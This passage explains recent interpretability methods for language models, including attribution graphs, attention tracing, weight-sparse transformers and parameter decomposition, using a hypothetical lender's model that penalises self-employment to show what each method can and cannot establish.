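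Finally, a person groups similar features by hand. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter matters here, so the researchers treat them as one. In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that make the model more likely to write the word's initial in the right position, and these activate features that make "DAG" more likely. Other features respond to the text being inside an acronym and to the N already being there. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it works mainly by directing attention, which the graph treats as fixed.

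### Checking the graph against the model

Researchers test a graph by changing a feature's activity in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of the features for each word in the acronym, the features for that word's initial weakened. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that favour "DA", as expected from the graph.

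These tests are easier to pass than they look. The researchers kept attention frozen, usually changed several features together, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They acknowledge that a direct edge is almost bound to pass, so the effects further along the path are the real test. And reversing the feature that favours an A in the middle of the acronym had little effect on the output until they made the change five times as strong.

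A broader experiment removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time. A feature's influence on another feature in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of removing it, so features that look important in a graph usually are important.

The researchers also made the same change in the local replacement and in the original model, then compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. The errors then compounded from layer to layer and were especially bad for the size of the effects. If a graph traces the refused applicant's result back to a feature for self-employment in an early layer, that feature probably did contribute, but the graph is a poor guide to what the model would have answered without it. Running the model on the same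 application from an employee would be a better test.

For some prompts, the graph explains nothing of interest. When asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B". The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the prompt but didn't show how the model picked the right year, because that happened through attention. Another prompt was a request for malware with its letters scrambled. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

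Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity decided the answer. Haiku has features that favour saying it can't answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. If the lender's model approved employees because a feature for a steady job suppressed a feature for refusal, the graph of an approval wouldn't show this unless someone already suspected it and added the inactive feature.

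### Connections that hold for every prompt

A thousand graphs would still describe only a thousand prompts, and averaging them could produce a picture that fits none of them. Ameisen and colleagues instead looked for connections that don't depend on the prompt. They multiply what the source feature writes, at all the layers between the two features, by what the target feature reads:

V(s,t) = ⟨ Σ W_dec(s→ℓ), W_enc(t) ⟩, summed over layers ℓ from the source's layer up to the one before the target's.

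The result, called a virtual weight, is large when the source writes the pattern the target responds to. On any prompt, the source's activity times V equals the part of the edge that doesn't pass through attention.

The difficulty is interference. Millions of features share much shorter lists of numbers, so their patterns overlap, and almost every pair gets some virtual weight. Many of these pairs are never active together, so the connection has no effect. For a feature that makes the model more likely to name a game, many of the strongest connections led to features with no clear relation to games. The researchers checked a sample of connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one-millionth of positive weights, a significant share joined features that were never active together.

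They therefore adjust each weight by how active the source is when the target is active. They call the result the target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA(s,t) = V(s,t) × E[a(s) a(t)] / E[a(t)],

where E is the average over a large sample of text. Suppose the target is a feature for refusing a loan, and four other features connect to it:

| Source feature | Virtual weight | Average activity when the refusal feature is active | TWERA |
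|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed with debts | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Medieval castles | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Formal letter | 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Has a guarantor | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The correction rightly removes the castles, which had a larger virtual weight than self-employment. But it ranks the formal letter first, despite a negligible connection, because that feature is very active in every refusal. It also removes the guarantor, which has a real and strong connection, because the guarantor prevents refusals and so the two features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues found that TWERA ranked many tiny weights highly, and they warn that it handles inhibition badly. It also ignores everything that passes through attention. But for the game feature, it kept sensible connections, such as one to ultimate frisbee, and filtered out many unrelated ones.

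### A map of addition, and a missing word

The approach worked best on a narrow task. The researchers gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections between these features made sense. For 36 + 59, some features combine the final digits 6 and 9 and promote answers ending in 5. Others combine the rough sizes of the two numbers and promote answers near 92. Together they give 95. The same kinds of connection appear across the other sums. For example, features for "7 + 8" also feed into the ones for answers ending in 5.

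Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model gave 91.

Addition is unusual because researchers can test a feature on every possible input. Even so, they mislabelled several features when they saw only ordinary text. For instance, they thought the feature for "6 + 9" responded to any sum ending in 5. Labels for vaguer concepts, such as a harmful request or a risky borrower, are probably less accurate, and nobody can check them against a complete list of cases.

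In a simple test outside arithmetic, the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during". They looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but found only features that covered some of them. Features also became more specialised as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder captures more of the computation, but its narrower features make it harder to recognise the same step in two different graphs. Specialised features can also leave odd gaps in general ones. For example, a feature for American cities might not activate for New York or Los Angeles.

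Ameisen and colleagues describe the field's aim as "globally interpretable units connected by interpretable edges which are globally valid". They say their own graphs are valid only locally.

Reading graphs is also slow. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read the graph of one prompt. In Google's small model Gemma-2-2B, a short factual prompt typically gives a graph of 600 to 5,000 features. The paper presents a program that runs a few related prompts and groups the features that respond to them in the same way. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, such as one for Texas and one that promotes the output "Austin".

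To check the groups, the researchers suppressed those for one case and amplified those for another, then looked at whether the answer changed. For example, switching from Dallas to a city in California should produce the answer Sacramento.

| Type of question | Switched, using the program's groups | Switched, using random features | Switched, using the most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
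| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters' first names | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The comparison shows that the groups capture more than a list of influential features does. But the rates are the best the researchers got for each pair of cases after trying different strengths and combinations of groups. Each set of groups also applies to questions with the same wording and structure. Automation makes local graphs less work to read, but it doesn't join them together.

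### Explaining attention

In July 2025, Anthropic added part of what frozen attention had hidden. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that decides how strongly one token draws on another. Each layer has several attention heads, which calculate such scores separately. If x is the list for the token that is looking back and y is the list for an earlier token, a head's score is

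xᵀ W y ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ).

W is a table of the head's weights. The right-hand side splits each list into its features, with patterns v and activities a and b, and leaves out some bias and error terms. The score then becomes a sum over pairs of features, so researchers can see which pairs contributed most. They also record how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph.

One of their prompts mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph showed only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". The new graph shows that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name on the earlier "Sally" in 3% to 10% of the heads, Haiku suggested common aunts' names instead.

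For the question about the war, the heads favoured any option where a feature for a correct answer was active, and did so more strongly when the text required a choice between options. This leaves unexplained how the model identified 1945 as correct.

The method still doesn't fully explain attention. Attention is divided among tokens, so one token may receive more because the others scored badly, and nobody has automated the search for such cases. To keep track of the heads, the researchers also built their graphs from a different kind of feature, and the effects that pass through the MLPs are no longer linear. The graphs explain more of each answer, but the researchers warn that the edges for these effects may hold only for the prompt in question.

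### Training a model that is easier to trace

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the replacement model by training a language model with fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training, leaving as few as about one in a thousand nonzero, so each neuron can read and write only a few numbers. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark.

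For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit, or set of parts, that could still do the task with everything else held at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

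The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. Later, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The main parts have only 41 connections in total to the rest of the model, so the researchers hope that one could understand this circuit without choosing a task first.

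Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket and averages the marks over all the tokens so far. If the average exceeds a threshold, the model writes two closing brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the list is 10 tokens long. A nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. A flat list with one opening bracket averages 0.1, so the model correctly writes one.

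The researchers could therefore predict mistakes on inputs they hadn't studied. A stray bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a flat list with two brackets. A very long nested list should dilute the average, which would be 0.1 for the example list at 20 tokens, and make the model write only one bracket. The model made both kinds of mistake. People can thus use an account of how a model handles a whole task to predict where it will fail, which they probably couldn't do with an attribution graph of one correctly closed list.

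But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way. Even the small circuits each took a researcher about a day of work. The bracket circuit's main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and lesser parts that the researchers left out of their account have another 1,217.

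They also tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one by translating between their activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A second experiment worked less well. If the approach can be made reliable, people could study the sparse model as a readable stand-in for the ordinary one. As with Anthropic's replacement model, they would still need to check whether the two work in the same way.

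### Dividing up the weights themselves

A more recent method divides up the model's own weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The work comes mainly from the interpretability company Goodfire. They write each table of weights W as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ,

where each piece c responds to one pattern, V, and writes another, U. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use across the model, and an average token needed 205 of them. Because the pieces come from attention as well as the MLPs, the method needs no frozen attention to find them.

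The researchers want explanations of single answers to combine into explanations of more and more of the model. They point out that a good match on each answer isn't enough for this. Someone could invent a separate piece for each training example, active only on that example, that reproduces the right output. These pieces would match perfectly but amount to a list of memorised answers.

Their solution is to require that the pieces an answer doesn't need make no difference to it, whether one removes all of them, some of them or part of each. If the model needs the pieces S₁ for the input x₁ and S₂ for x₂, both answers should then survive when the two sets are combined:

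f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂)  and  f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂).

The loan formula shows the difference between a good and a bad way of dividing a model into pieces. It can be divided into three pieces: income, minus debt, and minus debt again if the applicant is self-employed. Calculating the refused applicant's score takes all three pieces and gives 40 − 15 − 15 = 10. For an employee with the same finances, it takes only the first two and gives 25. Adding the third piece doesn't change the employee's score, so one can combine the two explanations.

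Now suppose someone explains the applicant's score with the pieces "income" and "minus twice the debt", and the employee's with "income" and "minus debt". Each explanation gives the right score, but adding all three pieces gives both people 40 − 30 − 15 = −5. Combining the explanations requires an extra rule about when each one applies.

Because checking every combination of thousands of pieces is impossible, the researchers train with random combinations and with an adversarial search for the most damaging one. The result withstands a weak search but not a strong one. Damage is the divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's, which is zero if they are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320.

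Complete resistance may be the wrong goal, because a determined search can exploit random noise in pieces that hardly matter. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance is enough for explanations to combine, and they suggest considering which removals people would make in practice. The model also lost some ability when only the pieces marked as needed were switched on, predicting text about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training.

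### Why the connections are still local

One case shows how misleading a small graph can be. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers found six pieces that, by themselves, raise this to 0.895. Four carry the information that a princess is female, and the other two respond to the verb by favouring a pronoun. The explanation is plausible and even works for "The lady lost her crown".

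But a search found a way to switch the remaining pieces on and off that lowered the probability of "her" below 0.0005. The six pieces are enough to promote the word but don't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. A graph that accounts for this needs 150 pieces, and an adversarial choice of the others still lowers the probability to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that much earlier work on circuits has the same fault, because it tested circuits only by removing everything outside them at once.

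The larger graphs do overlap. For "The prince lost his crown", 95 of the 150 pieces reappear in the same positions, including those that respond to the verb but not those that carry the information that a princess is female. In this example at least, one can recognise the same step in two answers, which wasn't possible with the features for "during".

Although the pieces may be general, the connections drawn between them are specific to one prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues calculate each connection from a gradient, the rate at which one piece's activity changes with another's on that prompt. Like gradients for a model's inputs, these can miss an important influence where the response is flat. They also reduce a relationship that may curve or depend on other pieces to a single number. Nobody can calculate the model's answer from the graph alone, and the researchers say that "we have not yet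 explained the network's computational graph". To explain it, they would have to describe how the pieces combine inside the neurons for any input. Their first analysis suggests that these combinations are simpler than they might have been.

General pieces are already somewhat useful for changing a model. The researchers edited one piece so that the model would complete every emoticon with a surprised face. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did this better than the edit and with fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on ten examples had fewer side effects on nearby text but more elsewhere. The researchers admit they chose a task that suited the method.

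### Are neurons readable after all?

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that explanations built from MLP neurons can be as compact as those built from features that researchers train a second network to find. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. These results challenge the assumption behind the search for better parts, which is that neurons are poor ones.

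They also traced a two-step task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented individual steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the model's output.

These results seem to conflict with Ameisen and colleagues' experiments, in which transcoder features beat neurons on every measure. But that comparison switched off all neurons below a certain level of activity, whereas Arora and colleagues use gradients to find the neurons that affect the answer. A weakly active neuron can still affect the answer, so the earlier comparison may have understated how well neurons perform.

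If neurons are readable, tracing takes less computation and is more faithful. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder for a model with nine billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Researchers who use neurons avoid this training, and they don't have to check whether a replacement works the same way as the original. They would still have to explain attention and find out how thousands of neurons combine on prompts that nobody has examined.

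### Complete or partial understanding

Researchers disagree about how much of a model they should try to understand. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants people to understand the inner workings of AI systems before the systems "reach an overwhelming level of power", and calls the present ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Bushnaq and colleagues hope to combine explanations into ever broader ones, "eventually approaching a complete reverse engineering of the model". They argue that without an account of a model's weights, it is hard to change the model predictably or know how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

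Gao and colleagues also describe full understanding as their ultimate goal. But because this would take too much compute for a frontier model, they propose that "we could save on compute by seeking to understand less". They would train a sparse model to stand in for the frontier model only on prompts that matter for safety, such as those involving deception or refusal. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, complete understanding may be impossible with any amount of compute.

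The two aims suit different questions. To show that a model penalises self-employment, an auditor needs to find only one path from that fact to a refusal and confirm it by changing the application. A partial account can be enough for this, and a rough graph is useful if it suggests where to look. To show that the model never penalises self-employment, the auditor must rule out every other path, including those active only in unusual applications. An account fitted to a chosen set of prompts can't rule them all out, because the penalty might appear only on prompts outside the set.

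Nobody can yet give the second kind of assurance for a large language model. Bushnaq and colleagues' account of a 67-million-parameter model is incomplete, and the lender's model would probably be thousands of times larger. For now, the auditor would have to combine whatever paths researchers can find with tests on a large sample of applications, and accept some risk of missing a rare penalty.
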